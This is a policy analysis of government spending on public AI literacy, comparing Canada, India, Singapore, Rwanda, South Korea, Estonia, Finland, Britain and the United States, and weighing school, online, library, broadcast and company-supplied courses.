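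Including the spending missing from the ratio would mostly raise the amount for children, students and workers. Retired people and others outside education and work depend on the public stream of the literacy initiative and whatever their library can offer. The federal share for them is therefore smaller than 0.6%, but calculating how much smaller would require a breakdown of the C$13 million.

A large ratio also does not prove that the smaller budget is too small. Processors are expensive and an online course costs almost nothing to copy, so a government that cared equally about both would still spend more on computing. The ratio is evidence of priorities only when the cheaper item could put more money to use. The literacy programme could, because the government has promised to reach seniors' centres and remote communities, which takes people as well as web pages.

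### Other countries

Spending per resident is a rough way to compare countries of different sizes. Canada has about 41.5 million people, so C$13 million is about 31 cents per person, over a period the government has not stated. Few countries publish a comparable figure. Most publish a total for AI, sometimes with a separate amount for skills, which tends to favour students and specialists.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees over five years. The government allotted about 8.8 billion of this, or 8.5%, to a part called FutureSkills, which comes to about 6 rupees per resident. That is a far larger share than Canada's 0.6%, but FutureSkills mainly supports AI courses and students at universities, along with data and AI laboratories in smaller cities. In November 2025, India launched YUVA AI for All, a free public course with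 a target of 10 million people. The FutureSkills figure does not show what that course costs.

Singapore funds some AI education outside its AI budget. In its 2024 budget the government committed more than S$1 billion over five years to computing power, talent and industry development in AI. The general public gets help through a separate scheme, SkillsFuture Credit, which gives citizens an allowance to spend on approved courses in many subjects, including AI. Those aged 25 and over received S$500 from 2016, and those aged 40 and over received another S$4,000 in 2024 for a narrower list of courses. The government cannot know in advance how much of the allowance people will spend on AI courses, but that spending is missing from the AI budget and is only part of the SkillsFuture total.

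Rwanda is an example of a poorer country that estimated what its plans would cost. Its 2023 national AI policy made skills and AI literacy its first priority area, and came with an estimated cost of about US$76.5 million over five years for the whole policy. Publishing an estimate does not set money aside, and a government that does so may be hoping that donors will pay. But it lets outsiders compare the plan with later spending, which was impossible for Canada's literacy promise in June.

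| Country | AI plan or package, per resident | Skills or literacy line, per resident | Why the figures are not like for like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$55 | C$0.31 | The literacy line leaves out CanCode, Job Bank and the provinces |
| India | 72 rupees (about C$1.10) | 6 rupees (about C$0.10) | The skills line is mainly for universities |
| Rwanda | US$5.50 (about C$8) | Not separated here | An estimated cost, not a budget |
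| Singapore | S$165 (about C$175) | In a separate scheme | The package is for computing, talent and industry |

The conversions use rough exchange rates and recent population figures. They ignore differences in wages, which matter for anything taught in person because a trainer in Kigali costs much less than one in Toronto. Relative to income, Rwanda's plan is more expensive than Canada's strategy. Its cost per person is about 0.5% of average annual income, compared with less than 0.1% for Canada's.

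The table cannot be used to rank countries by how much they spend on public AI education. A ranking would need figures for the same thing in each country, such as free teaching for adults outside work and formal education, and most governments don't record that spending separately. The table does show that the two skills budget lines that can be separated are small, and that the Indian one is mostly for people who are already students.

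### Why the sums are small

Public education about AI seems to lose out in budgets as much for administrative reasons as because of indifference, and Canada has examples of most of these reasons.

No single ministry is responsible for public AI literacy. In Canada, the innovation department leads the initiative, the employment department runs the Job Bank courses, and there is no federal education department. When ministers negotiate a budget, each defends the programmes that their own officials run, and no department is specifically responsible for adults who are neither students nor job seekers. A department that pays for a course also has no savings to show the finance ministry when the course prevents a fraud, because the gains go to the would-be victim, the bank and the police.

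Results also arrive late, and the best of them go unrecorded, because nobody counts the mistakes people avoid. By contrast, a minister can announce within a year how many companies have received subsidised computing power. Officials can count registrations just as quickly, which gives them a reason to set targets for reach and to choose the cheapest way of raising it. We would expect this pressure to produce a jump like the one from 3,000 trained teachers to 50,000 reached, although the government has not explained the change.

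In Canada, as in many federal countries, the federal government does not run schools. Ottawa can offer teachers free materials but cannot put AI on the curriculum or give teachers time to prepare. It pays non-profit organisations through CanCode, the programme that Global News said would deliver the strategy's school training. The provinces and teachers can ignore the offer or object to it. In October the Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) said it was concerned that the literacy initiative puts adoption before safety. A federal minister who cannot count on schools to use a course has less reason to seek a larger budget for it.

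Teaching still needs funding after a one-off grant ends, partly because a course on AI needs revising at least every year. The educators' target for Canada runs to 2031. If the C$13 million has to last until then, it comes to about C$2.6 million a year for three courses in two languages and support for every participating college and community group. If it runs out sooner, Amii will need another grant or a company's help to meet the target.

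Companies' free courses weaken the case for a budget as well. A finance official who sees that Google has already promised to train two million Canadians can fairly ask what another C$13 million would add. Supporters of the budget then have to identify something the free courses don't do, such as teaching people who will never find them, and estimate what it would cost. Using the librarian's figures above, giving one session each to 500,000 people who need help in person would cost about C$6.7 million, half of what Canada has set aside for everyone.

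## What to teach, to whom and through which channel

A ministry deciding what people should learn about AI can draw on content standards that several bodies have published. These list what a learner should know or be able to do by the end of a course. Two standards from 2026, one for schoolchildren and one for workers, differ so much that a person could meet the workers' standard without learning how AI works.

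### Two standards, item by item

The OECD and the European Commission launched the AILit Framework, their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, in June 2026. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on the draft, according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. The final version has 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it (mostly deciding which work to give it) and shaping it. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with a classroom activity for each.

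Skills England, the government agency for skills training, published a much shorter list in January. Its *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) has six skills: writing clear instructions, using AI for routine tasks, using simple automation software, adjusting a tool's settings, understanding the risks of using AI, and analysing information with it.

| Topic | AILit Framework | Skills England |
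|---|---|---|
| Recognising AI | Finding it in everyday products, including where it runs in the background | Not included |
| How AI works | Learning from data, probabilities, fixed rules compared with learned patterns | Not included |
| Giving instructions | Comparing two prompts and explaining why one got better feedback | Writing clear instructions, choosing tone and settings |
| Handing over tasks | Splitting a job between people and AI, then monitoring it | Automating routine work such as reminders |
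| Failures | Invented facts, varying answers to the same request, chatbots built to persuade or flatter | Checking accuracy and spotting errors |
| Choosing not to use AI | A competence of its own | Deciding when to use one's own judgement |
| Privacy | Weighing convenience against tracking | Choosing privacy settings |
| Bias | Causes and effects on particular groups | Not included |
| Copyright, the environment, influence on opinion | Included | Not included |
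| Job losses | Not included | Not included |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | Not included | Not included |

Suppose an office manager uses a chatbot to summarise job applications. Someone trained to the Skills England benchmark should compare the summaries with the applications and correct mistakes. Someone taught the school framework's competences should also ask whether the tool describes some groups of applicants less favourably, and whether to use it for this task at all.

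The benchmark doesn't explain how AI works, which weakens it even for its own purpose. Knowing that a chatbot builds its text from learned patterns lets a worker see why a fluent, neatly formatted answer may still be wrong. Without that knowledge, a worker who has heard that "AI is not always accurate" has to guess where the errors will be.

The government uses Skills England's benchmark as the quality test for free AI training "for all", although the agency wrote it for basic skills at work and never meant it as a civics course. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) explains that the agency developed the benchmark with industry experts and then assessed courses from companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft against it. Anyone who completes a course covering all six skills gets a virtual badge. The benchmark sets no minimum depth for any skill, so the badge does not show whether a learner spent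 five minutes or an hour on risks.

Both standards leave out two widely discussed risks, mass unemployment and AI systems that escape human control. The draft of the school framework had a heading on how AI is changing work, which appears in AVID Open Access' *An AI Literacy Framework*, but the knowledge statements behind the final competences have no such heading. Experts disagree about both risks, which may make them awkward to teach, but history and economics teachers regularly handle disputed subjects. A lesson can explain why some researchers expect a loss of control and others doubt it, then let pupils debate the question.

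Both standards need changes to suit a retired person. A ministry writing a course for the general public could start with the basic level of the framework's "engage" group, add the benchmark's advice on giving instructions, and write its own material on fraud, jobs and loss of control.

### Writing material that lasts

Course writers like to list what AI cannot do because such lists are reassuring and easy to remember, but they are the part of a course that goes out of date first. The OECD and European Union's school framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), aims for a literacy "that endures as technologies emerge", yet one of its knowledge statements is that AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality" despite simulating them.

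That sentence could be a claim about what goes on inside the system, for example that it produces arguments without understanding them. Philosophers dispute that, and no classroom exercise will settle it. The sentence could also mean that AI does badly at tasks requiring critical thinking or originality. Pupils will probably understand it this second way, and they can test it at home. When a chatbot finds a flaw in their essay that the teacher missed, they have a reason to doubt the rest of the lesson, including the parts that are true.

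The same framework's activity on travel advice is a better model. Pupils plan a tourist's visit to their home town, get restaurant suggestions from an AI tool and check elsewhere whether the places exist, are still open and would appeal to the visitor. The lesson still works if next year's tool invents no restaurants, because pupils practise checking claims against other sources. They may also find that the tool was right, which is worth learning too.

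Most claims about capability can be turned into a habit of this kind:

| Claim that dates | Habit to teach instead |
|---|---|
| "AI pictures get hands wrong" | Find out who first published the picture and whether anyone reliable confirms it |
| "Chatbots can't do arithmetic" | Recalculate the one figure that the decision depends on |
| "Chatbots don't know recent news" | Open the source and look at its date |
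| "AI only answers questions" | Before connecting an account, find out what the tool can send, buy or delete |
| "AI can't give medical advice" | Ask how much harm a wrong answer would do, and who could check it |

A course that taught only habits would be vague, and people want to know what today's tools can do. The solution is to keep the habits and the basic explanation of how systems learn from data in the main text, and to put the examples, product names, prices and known failures on a separate sheet. The sheet gives the date of the last check and names the person responsible for the next one. Somebody has to rerun every example, perhaps every three months, and delete those that no longer work. Replacing a sheet is much cheaper than re-recording a video.

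Even exercises that look timeless need this treatment. In the framework's game "AI or Not", pupils sort devices and apps by whether they use AI, and the right answers can change when a manufacturer updates its software. Asking pupils how they could find out whether a product uses AI keeps the game useful for longer.

Checking habits can also fail, because people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right, and the page they open to confirm a chatbot's claim may itself be unchecked chatbot output. Few people will follow advice to always check, so it is more realistic to teach them to check when a mistake would harm their health or finances, and to look for a source that has something to lose by being wrong, such as a pharmacist or a bank.

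### Comparing the channels

The same lesson costs very different amounts, and reaches very different people, depending on who delivers it.

| Channel | Reach | Cost | Main weakness | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Nearly all children, but no one who has left | High, mostly teachers' time and sometimes devices | Teachers need preparation | Schools opt out, or trained teachers never give the lesson |
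| Online courses | Anyone online, but mainly people already interested | High to build, very low for each extra learner | Most people do not finish | Enrolment grows without completions, or nobody updates the course |
| Libraries and community groups | Limited by staff and seats, but open to people who are offline | Similar for every session | Hard to expand | Confident people fill the seats |
| Broadcast and post | Almost everyone | Low per person | One message and no practice | People remember the slogan and behave as before |

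### Schools in South Korea and Estonia

South Korea's AI textbooks show how badly a programme delivered through schools can go. They were digital products that used AI to personalise lessons in subjects such as mathematics and English, so an auditor should not count them as AI literacy in the strict sense. The difficulties of getting them into classrooms still matter to a government that wants teachers to take on an AI course.

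South Korea's government spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about US$850 million) on its AI textbook programme, including equipment and teacher training, and publishers invested around 800 billion won, according to a report carried by Scroll.in. The public spending comes to about US$170 for each of the country's roughly five million school pupils. When term began in March 2025, 33% of schools had adopted the textbooks, according to Việt Nam News' *AI digital textbooks in South Korea off to shaky start* (2025). Four months later the textbooks lost their official status and became supplementary material. Take-up had risen to a little over 37%, but it fell to 19.9% the following semester, according to Lao Động's *AI and difficulties applied in education*.

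Some of the problems were with the textbooks themselves. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* lists software glitches, factual errors and students who could not concentrate on screens, and notes that many teachers had more work instead of less. Parents had objected before the launch, and more than 56,000 people signed a petition in 2024, many of them worried about how much time children already spent on devices.

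Teachers were also unprepared. In a union survey in December 2024, three months before the launch, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers called the training they had been offered insufficient, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*. When a union opposes a policy, members who share its view tend to be more likely to respond, so the true figure may be lower, but even a much lower figure would be worrying.

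A lack of money does not explain this. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* puts the allocation for teacher training at about US$0.74 billion for 2024 to 2026, or very roughly US$1,500 for every teacher in Korea. (This overlaps with the 1.2 trillion won, so the two should not be added.) But the government put the textbooks into classrooms a little over a year into the three-year training budget, without waiting for most of the training.

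The reversal also hurt suppliers. Park (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, a report for the Korean newspaper ETNews, describes education technology companies that have laid off developers and cut back on hiring and new projects. Fewer firms may be willing to bid for the next Korean programme.

Estonia started smaller. Its AI Leap programme, a partnership between the state and private companies, began in September 2025 with a plan to give about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades access to AI tools and to train about 3,000 teachers, roughly one for every seven pupils. Vocational schools and the next intake of pupils were to join only after the first year, so that early mistakes would affect two year groups instead of the whole school system.

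AI Leap is closer to AI literacy than the Korean textbooks were, because it is meant to teach pupils to use AI well in their studies. Access to a chatbot does not do this by itself. Estonian adults have become much more confident about AI without scoring any better on the Melbourne study's questions, and the same could easily happen to teenagers with free accounts. Whether it does depends mainly on what the 3,000 teachers ask them to do. Estonia is also small enough to bring a large share of its upper secondary teachers into one programme within a year, which South Korea could not do.

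Rostan reports in *Your AILit Framework is Here!* that only about one in three teachers in a 2024 OECD survey used AI, and that most of the others felt they lacked the knowledge to teach with it. The framework responds by fitting AI into existing subjects instead of adding a new one, and by including activities that need no AI tool. In one, a pupil plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and the class watches what happens when an item doesn't match any of them. A teacher can learn to run this activity in an afternoon, and software updates won't affect it. A ministry short of money would do better to prepare teachers for ten lessons like this than to buy licences for a product those teachers have not seen.

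### Elements of AI

Finland's Elements of AI is the best documented online AI course for the general public. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched it in May 2018. Its six chapters cover what AI is, problem solving, real applications, machine learning, neural networks and the effects of AI on society. The OECD described it as a ten-hour course, but the university estimates that it takes 30 to 60 hours.

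Public and private money paid for the Elements of AI course, whose supporters included two Finnish ministries, the European Commission, an industry foundation and a cultural foundation (Heintz and Roos, 2021, *Elements of AI*). Finland then marked its 2019 presidency of the European Union by offering the course in all the EU's official languages. The economy ministry set aside €1,679,000 for this, according to The Nomad Today's *Finland to offer EU citizens free online training*.

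The first target was to educate 1% of Finns, about 54,000 people. After four months, the University of Helsinki's *Finland is challenging the entire world to understand AI* reported that the course had got 1% of the population studying the basics. By then nearly 90,000 people from 80 countries had enrolled and 7,500 had finished. Even if all 7,500 had been Finnish, they would have made up about 0.14% of the population, so Finland reached its target by counting enrolments.

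| When and where | Enrolled | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018, worldwide | Nearly 90,000 | 7,500 (8%) |
| Spring 2021, European Union | 244,902 | 15.9% |
| May 2021, worldwide | More than 680,000 | More than 80,000 (11.9%) |
| 2021, Swedish version | 33,184 | 19.4% |
| 2019–2020, for credit at Linköping University, Sweden | More than 5,300 | 48% |

These are good results for a free online course, given that Heintz and Roos cite an average completion rate of 3.1% across edX, a large American platform. The Swedish credit students did best, probably because they had something to gain by finishing and had already shown some commitment by applying to a university. They also had to pass a short test under their own names, whereas the ordinary certificate requires learners to attempt at least 90% of the exercises and get half of them right.

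Completion figures for Finland itself are less certain. In the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries*, the rector said about 2% of Finns had completed the course. That would be some 110,000 people, more than had finished it worldwide at the time, so the rector must have meant enrolments.

The European expansion also aimed to enrol 1% of the population, about 4.5 million people, but by spring 2021 it had enrolled 0.055%. Croatia and Latvia did much better than the average, reaching 0.5% and 0.4%. Finland had built support at home through a public challenge in which more than 200 organisations promised to train their staff, and translating the course was not enough to reproduce that elsewhere.

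Dividing the €1,679,000 by the European enrolments gives about €7 per person, or about €43 for each of the roughly 39,000 who finished. The true cost per extra learner could be higher, because some of those people probably enrolled in countries such as Sweden that already had the course, or lower, because more people have enrolled since. Even €43 is very cheap for at least 30 hours of study.

A course can also take little staff time to run. At Linköping, the credit course initially took about 10% of a lecturer's time and about 60% of an assistant's. After staff automated most of the administration, a master's student working one day a week handled the daily work, with some help from the assistant, the lecturer and an administrator.

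The weakness of Elements of AI is in who takes it. Women made up 37% of the first participants and are now about 40%, which its makers say is more than double the usual share in computer science. A quarter of participants are over 45. But the Swedish students who took the course for credit were 33 on average, and all had finished secondary school, because the university requires it. The makers have not published the education levels of other participants. A Harvard–MIT study of other open online courses found that 65% of learners already had a degree and 3% came from underserved groups, according to Higher Ed Dive. If Elements of AI draws a similar mix, most of its learners would have managed without it.

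Elements of AI now has more than 2 million registered participants, but that total can only grow, so maintenance is a better indicator of whether the course is in decline. Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI* reports that in July 2026 the Austrian version had no active partner and the provider was sending Austrians to the German one. The course also promises to teach what AI can and can't do, and that part needs rewriting most often.

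### Libraries, community groups and people who are rarely online

Adults with few digital skills may need help with a password or a mouse before they start learning about AI. In Britain, FutureDotNow's *The AI-embedded Essential Digital Skills Framework* adds AI to an existing list of digital tasks for workers, which now includes recognising scams made more convincing by AI and knowing that companies may use what people post online to train AI systems. The list is part of a wider framework that starts with turning on a device.

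In November 2026, Das and colleagues published a simulation of reactions to Canada's strategy that is relevant to these adults. The participants were 3,200 simulated people run on a language model, GPT-5-mini, each with a profile taken from a real respondent to the OECD's adult skills survey. Each one rated 20 policies from the strategy on a six-point scale for support, effect on AI literacy and personal benefit.

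Almost all support ratings (99.5%) were in the upper half of the scale. Expected benefit depended heavily on how much the person in the profile used digital technology at home. Benefit ratings were favourable in 63.4% of cases for heavier users, 47.0% for lighter users and 12.3% for people who had never used a digital device. The pattern reversed for free introductory AI education, with 94.8% of ratings favourable for lighter users and 82.9% for heavier users. Das and colleagues conclude that governments should design literacy programmes first for adults with the least digital experience.

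The conclusion is sensible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. Only 48 of the 3,200 profiles described people who had never used a device. Each profile stated the person's level of digital use, so the ratings may reflect what the model assumes about people with that label. Language models also tend to agree with whatever they are shown, which may explain the near-perfect support. The profiles stop at age 65, so the simulation leaves out many of the retired people a library programme would most want to reach.

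A ministry can still use the output as a list of questions to put to real people. In one simulated conversation, an agent proposed that AI tools could teach beginners how to use them. The agent with a never-user's profile replied that such help would "come too late" and asked for loaned devices, short sessions at libraries, a telephone helpline and printed guides. In another conversation, an agent raised the possibility that a training allowance might reduce someone's social assistance. An official could check that in a morning, before the programme launches.

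Staff time limits the reach of this channel. If 1,000 libraries each ran one session a week for 12 people, 40 weeks a year, they would offer 480,000 places. At the earlier estimate of C$160 in staff time per session at a Canadian library, this would cost C$6.4 million a year. That figure leaves out rooms, devices and persuading people to come. Sessions for beginners may also take twice as long, or need one helper for every three people.

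Persuading people to come is the hardest part. A poster about an "AI workshop" will attract people who are already curious about AI, so a library can fill every seat without reaching anyone it set out to help. Staff can check for this by asking people at the door whether they have used a chatbot before. Adding ten minutes on AI to something people already attend, such as a session on avoiding fraud or a lunch club, may work better.

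Confident people need a different approach. In the Canadian survey data, men with degrees were among the most likely to overrate their own skills, and they are unlikely to sign up for an introductory AI course. Das and colleagues suggest giving them separate lessons on checking AI output. Employers and professional bodies are better placed than libraries to do this because they can add a short test of judgement to mandatory staff training.

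### Broadcast and postal campaigns

Television, radio and post are the only channels here that reach people who have no internet connection and never leave home. A £2 million campaign seen by 10 million people would cost 20p per person, far less than any course. If one in fifty of them changed a habit as a result, each changed habit would cost £10, which is still cheap. If nobody did, the government would have spent £2 million without changing any habits, but it could still report that the campaign reached 10 million people.

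A campaign therefore needs a message that people can act on without further teaching, such as "If a relative phones to ask for money, hang up and ring them back on the number you already have." This advice holds however good voice imitation becomes, and it also works against fraudsters who don't use AI. People could not act on "Understand AI" alone, and a blanket warning such as "don't trust AI" would put some of them off tools that serve them well.

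Broadcasting works best when it directs people to help. An advertisement can end with a helpline number or the address of the nearest library, which helps the library reach people who would have ignored its poster. Ministers have to fund that help along with the advertising. If an advertisement reaches 10 million people and the helpline has four staff, most callers won't get through, and those with the fewest digital skills have nowhere else to ask.

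## How to use courses supplied by AI companies

A ministry that cannot afford its own helplines and courses can ask AI companies for theirs. Most large AI companies already run introductory courses and want governments to recommend them. When a company provides courses in kind, it pays for the teaching and decides most of what people learn. Britain has built a national programme this way, and the White House has collected pledges of free teaching from dozens of organisations.

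### What the state gains

A programme built on existing courses can start quickly. When British ministers expanded their scheme in January 2026, Microsoft's UK chief executive said the company had already given AI training to more than 1.5 million people in the country. The supplier also pays to write, host and update its courses, leaving the state to pay for choosing and advertising them.

Company courses are also easier to keep current. A supplier knows before anyone else when its chatbot's menus will change, and can revise the lesson the same day. Suppliers can launch courses in less time than many governments would need to choose a contractor. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised in September 2025 to certify American workers in using its tools, and launched its first certification courses that December.

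Suppliers can reach workers through employers, who are often their customers, and can also offer courses in public buildings. Ten American states now offer Google's AI training and career certificates through local libraries and colleges, according to the company's announcement, *10 states team up with Google on free AI training* (Gevelber, 2026). People also sometimes need to learn a particular product. A clerk whose office has just bought Microsoft's assistant will get more from Microsoft's course than from a general one.

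### What suppliers have reason to leave out

A company gains when learners go on to use its product, and this affects what it teaches. OpenAI promised the White House that it would certify people "in use of our tools", and one of its first courses was *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*. The British government's AI Skills Hub gives 14 free foundation courses the most prominent place on its website. Carmi and colleagues found that all 14 came from large American organisations and taught people on those organisations' own platforms.

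These courses carry a risk of "lock-in". Someone who has learned one company's menus and saved a year's work in its format will find switching a nuisance, and employers tend to buy what their staff already know. Carmi and colleagues cite American court documents about Google's efforts to get its software into schools, including a slide that reads "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life."

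AI companies have a reason to teach people to check answers, because a customer who gets into trouble over an invented fact may leave. They have much less reason to teach people when a rival's tool is better for a task, when a task needs no AI, or how to challenge an employer's use of their software. Carmi and colleagues found little on such questions on the hub, but they are critics who surveyed a website and did not score company courses against independent ones.

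A ministry could make that comparison in a few weeks. It would give reviewers transcripts of the 14 courses and of some independent ones, such as Elements of AI, with the makers' names removed. The reviewers would count the minutes each course spends on errors, privacy, bias and deciding not to use AI. They would also note whether a company ever shows its own product making a mistake, which is probably the quickest test of how frank a course is.

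Suppliers can withdraw their courses and tools, and some offers are temporary from the start. Microsoft pledged to the White House that it would give every American school pupil free access to its Copilot assistant "for the academic year". After that, schools must pay or rewrite any lesson that depends on it. Independent courses can also end, as the Austrian version of Elements of AI did, but a government that owns a course or holds an open licence to it can find someone else to run it.

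Free subscriptions tied to a course need particular care. Suppose a government offers residents a year of a chatbot that normally costs £20 a month if they finish a two-hour course. For a million people, the subscriptions would be worth £240 million at list price, which makes the offer look very generous. But if one in ten kept paying afterwards, the supplier would collect £24 million a year. Completion figures would also become a less reliable measure of learning, since people would click through the lessons to get the subscription. Canada's promise of an AI agent for every post-secondary student raises the same questions about who supplies it and what happens when the free period ends.

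Employers also want independent advice. The *AI Skills Report* from the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents businesses, says that many smaller firms lack impartial help in choosing between "competing vendor claims". This complaint is more persuasive from the CBI than from campaigners, because the CBI favours rapid adoption of AI and the group behind the report included Amazon.

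### Britain's AI Skills Boost

In June 2025 Keir Starmer, then UK prime minister, announced a partnership with technology companies to give 7.5 million workers essential AI skills by 2030. The government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people* lists Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the backers. In January 2026 the government raised the target to 10 million workers, nearly a third of the workforce, including at least 2 million employees of small and medium-sized firms. Ministers presented the expansion as "free AI training for all", but the government's *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026) describes its purpose as "workforce readiness".

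Eleven companies founded the programme: Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. The January expansion added Cisco, Cognizant, Multiverse and Pax8, along with the National Health Service, two government departments, the association of local councils and five business bodies, including the CBI. With the accountancy firm PwC, the programme had 25 partners, 16 of them companies. The OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026) describes them as 23 major technology companies, which overstates the industry's share and leaves out the partners best placed to reach people through their jobs. Adobe joined in June (Adobe, 2026).

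In *Free AI training for all*, UK ministers called the government's AI training the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson's government started the Open University. The programme aims to reach 10 million workers, compared with about 2 million Open University degrees. However, a degree takes years, while the shortest of the free AI courses takes less than 20 minutes.

PwC, the programme's delivery partner, designed the AI Skills Hub with Innovate UK, a public funding agency, and launched it in 2025. PwC UK (2026) reported that more than 2,000 users had registered and started learning in seven months, and that the project had run more than 65 events in cities including Cardiff, Belfast and Bradford. It did not give the value of its contract. Carmi and colleagues put the possible cost to taxpayers at £4.1 million, but say the precise amount is unknown.

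If that figure is right, the hub had cost about £2,000 for each registered user by January. That calculation is unfair to the hub, because the money presumably also paid for the events and for work still to come. Spread over 10 million workers, the same sum would be 41p each. Neither number means much until the government publishes the contract's value, its length and the number of people who learned something through the hub. The first place to look is the award notice in the government's online contracts register.

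#### What is on the hub

Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, analysed the hub's catalogue for the education newspaper FE Week in the week of the January launch. About 60% of the more than 590 courses charged a fee. Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied 137 of the courses, and only four of those charged a fee. Many of the other listings were adverts that sent users to the providers' own websites.

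"Free AI training for all" is therefore true of the foundation courses and most of what the three biggest suppliers offer, but not of the whole catalogue. This gives the big companies an advantage, whether or not anyone planned it. A learner with no money to spend will end up with Microsoft, Google or Amazon, because smaller colleges and training firms depend on fees and cannot give courses away to win customers for other products.

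Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told FE Week that charging fees a few clicks into a "free" scheme could exclude the people who most need support. She feared the hub could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses". She also found it hard to navigate and doubted that it would help people with low skills. According to Adobe, 18% of UK workers lack essential digital skills, and a programme delivered mainly online would struggle to reach them.

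#### A million completions

When it raised the target, the government announced that the programme had already delivered a million courses. According to its own notes, the number is based on "self-reported calculations" by the 11 founding companies. Patel reports that it includes courses taken by the companies' own employees. DSIT, the technology department, refused to give FE Week the figures for each company and course, citing "commercial sensitivity".

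Hardly any of the million course completions can have come through the hub, since its 2,000 users would have had to finish 500 courses each. Most must have come from the companies' own training, some of which they would have run without any government programme. Microsoft says it trained 1.5 million people, more than the total that all 11 companies reported, but it did not say over what period.

By June 2026 the programme had recorded more than 1.7 million course completions, but its target is 10 million workers by the end of 2030. Completions rose by about 160,000 a month between January and June, slightly more than the 150,000 or so a month needed if each one represented a different worker. If the average learner takes two courses, 1.7 million completions represent 850,000 people, and the pace is half what is needed. The companies could show how many people they have trained by counting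 learners instead of certificates, at least within each company.

The government has answered its critics by saying that Skills England checked a selection of the courses against its benchmark. Phil Smith, who chairs Skills England, said in the government's January announcement that the agency had worked "rapidly" with technology firms to make sure the courses offer what employers need. Pember objected that it was unclear how the courses align with national digital skills standards.

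The check is better than nothing, but it covers only some of the courses, and a good syllabus does not show how many people finished. Smith also co-chairs the Digital Skills Council, which advises DSIT. Its members include senior figures from Multiverse and techUK, both partners in the programme. There is no sign that this influenced the assessment, but the agency could avoid any doubt by using a reviewer without such links.

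### Where the British money goes

The companies provide the free courses, and none of the large sums in the government's announcements pays for them. The table shows what the money is for and what it offers a retired bus driver, who is neither a worker nor a student.

| Money | Amount | Who gets it | What a retired person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechFirst, June 2025 | £187 million | Digital and AI teaching, mainly for secondary pupils | Perhaps a community project |
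| TechLocal, part of TechFirst | £27 million over four years | Employers and education providers that win bids | Nothing directly |
| AI Skills Hub | Possibly £4.1 million | PwC, for designing and running it | Online courses written for workers |
| Adoption package, June 2026 | Over £200 million | Mostly businesses | Little |
| Budget package, October 2026 | Over £600 million | Mostly security work, AI companies and research | No public course among the main items |
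| AI Upskilling Challenge Fund, November 2026 | Over £800,000 | Four training projects in Barnsley | Taster sessions, if they live there |

TechLocal is meant to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs, and to pay for new degrees, traineeships and work experience. The OECD lists £7.8 million for developing the degrees and traineeships at universities and colleges. This is specialist education and job creation rather than public AI literacy, though it may be useful to the people who get places.

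Ministers announced the June package at a summit on AI adoption (Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). According to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, £100 million will go to Bridge AI, a scheme that matches British companies with British AI suppliers, and £53 million to other adoption projects, including £4 million for scholars' industry placements. Each AI Growth Zone, an area the government has chosen for AI investment, gets £5 million to help local businesses adopt AI and to train local workers.

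Accounts of that summit mention a second £200 million, which could easily be added to the first by mistake. techUK (2026), the technology industry's trade body, lists "£200 million through TechFirst", including training for 400,000 young people in the most disadvantaged schools. TechFirst already had a budget of £187 million a year earlier, so most of this is probably the same money. techUK also lists £20 million for an alliance of employers, unions and young people that will examine entry-level jobs.

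John Healey, the new chancellor, announced the October package just before the Budget. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) puts the total at more than £600 million. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre for finding software vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defence. These four items come to £415 million, about two-thirds of the total. Another £60 million goes to a fund that invests in British AI companies.

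Healey promised not to leave workers behind, and the package includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. Koopman reports an extra £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, which does this research, and the two figures probably overlap. The research may help ministers decide whom to train, but it doesn't provide any training. Among the main items, a centre in Manchester to develop AI talent comes closest to teaching.

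Under the biosecurity plan, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million of credits for using their models at a new government laboratory. This could affect the independence of the training scheme, because a department that relies on a company for one programme may find it awkward to publish a critical review of that company's course in another.

The Barnsley funding is far smaller than the other sums, but it is the only one that clearly pays for teaching adults in person. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) describes the four projects. Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and care staff and to the wider community. The company Atheni will train 140 people, most of them aged 40 or over, at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms, using each firm's own documents. Another project will help 100 residents,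 including women returning to work, and the last will support 20 small businesses. Two earlier pilots, described in the Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training* (2026), help people use AI to apply for jobs and prepare for interviews.

Ministers hope the projects will become a national blueprint. For that to happen, they need to publish what each project cost and what its learners could do afterwards, so that other towns can compare a college van with a free Google course.

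### The White House pledges

President Trump's order on AI education relied on companies for much of its teaching material, and in September 2025 the administration published what they had offered. The White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* prints each pledge in the organisation's own words. Some can be checked:

| Organisation | Pledge | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Code.org | Engage 25 million learners in an "Hour of AI" | School year 2025–26 |
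| Microsoft | Free Copilot for every school pupil | "The academic year" |
| Google | US$150 million in grants for AI education and digital wellbeing | Within three years |
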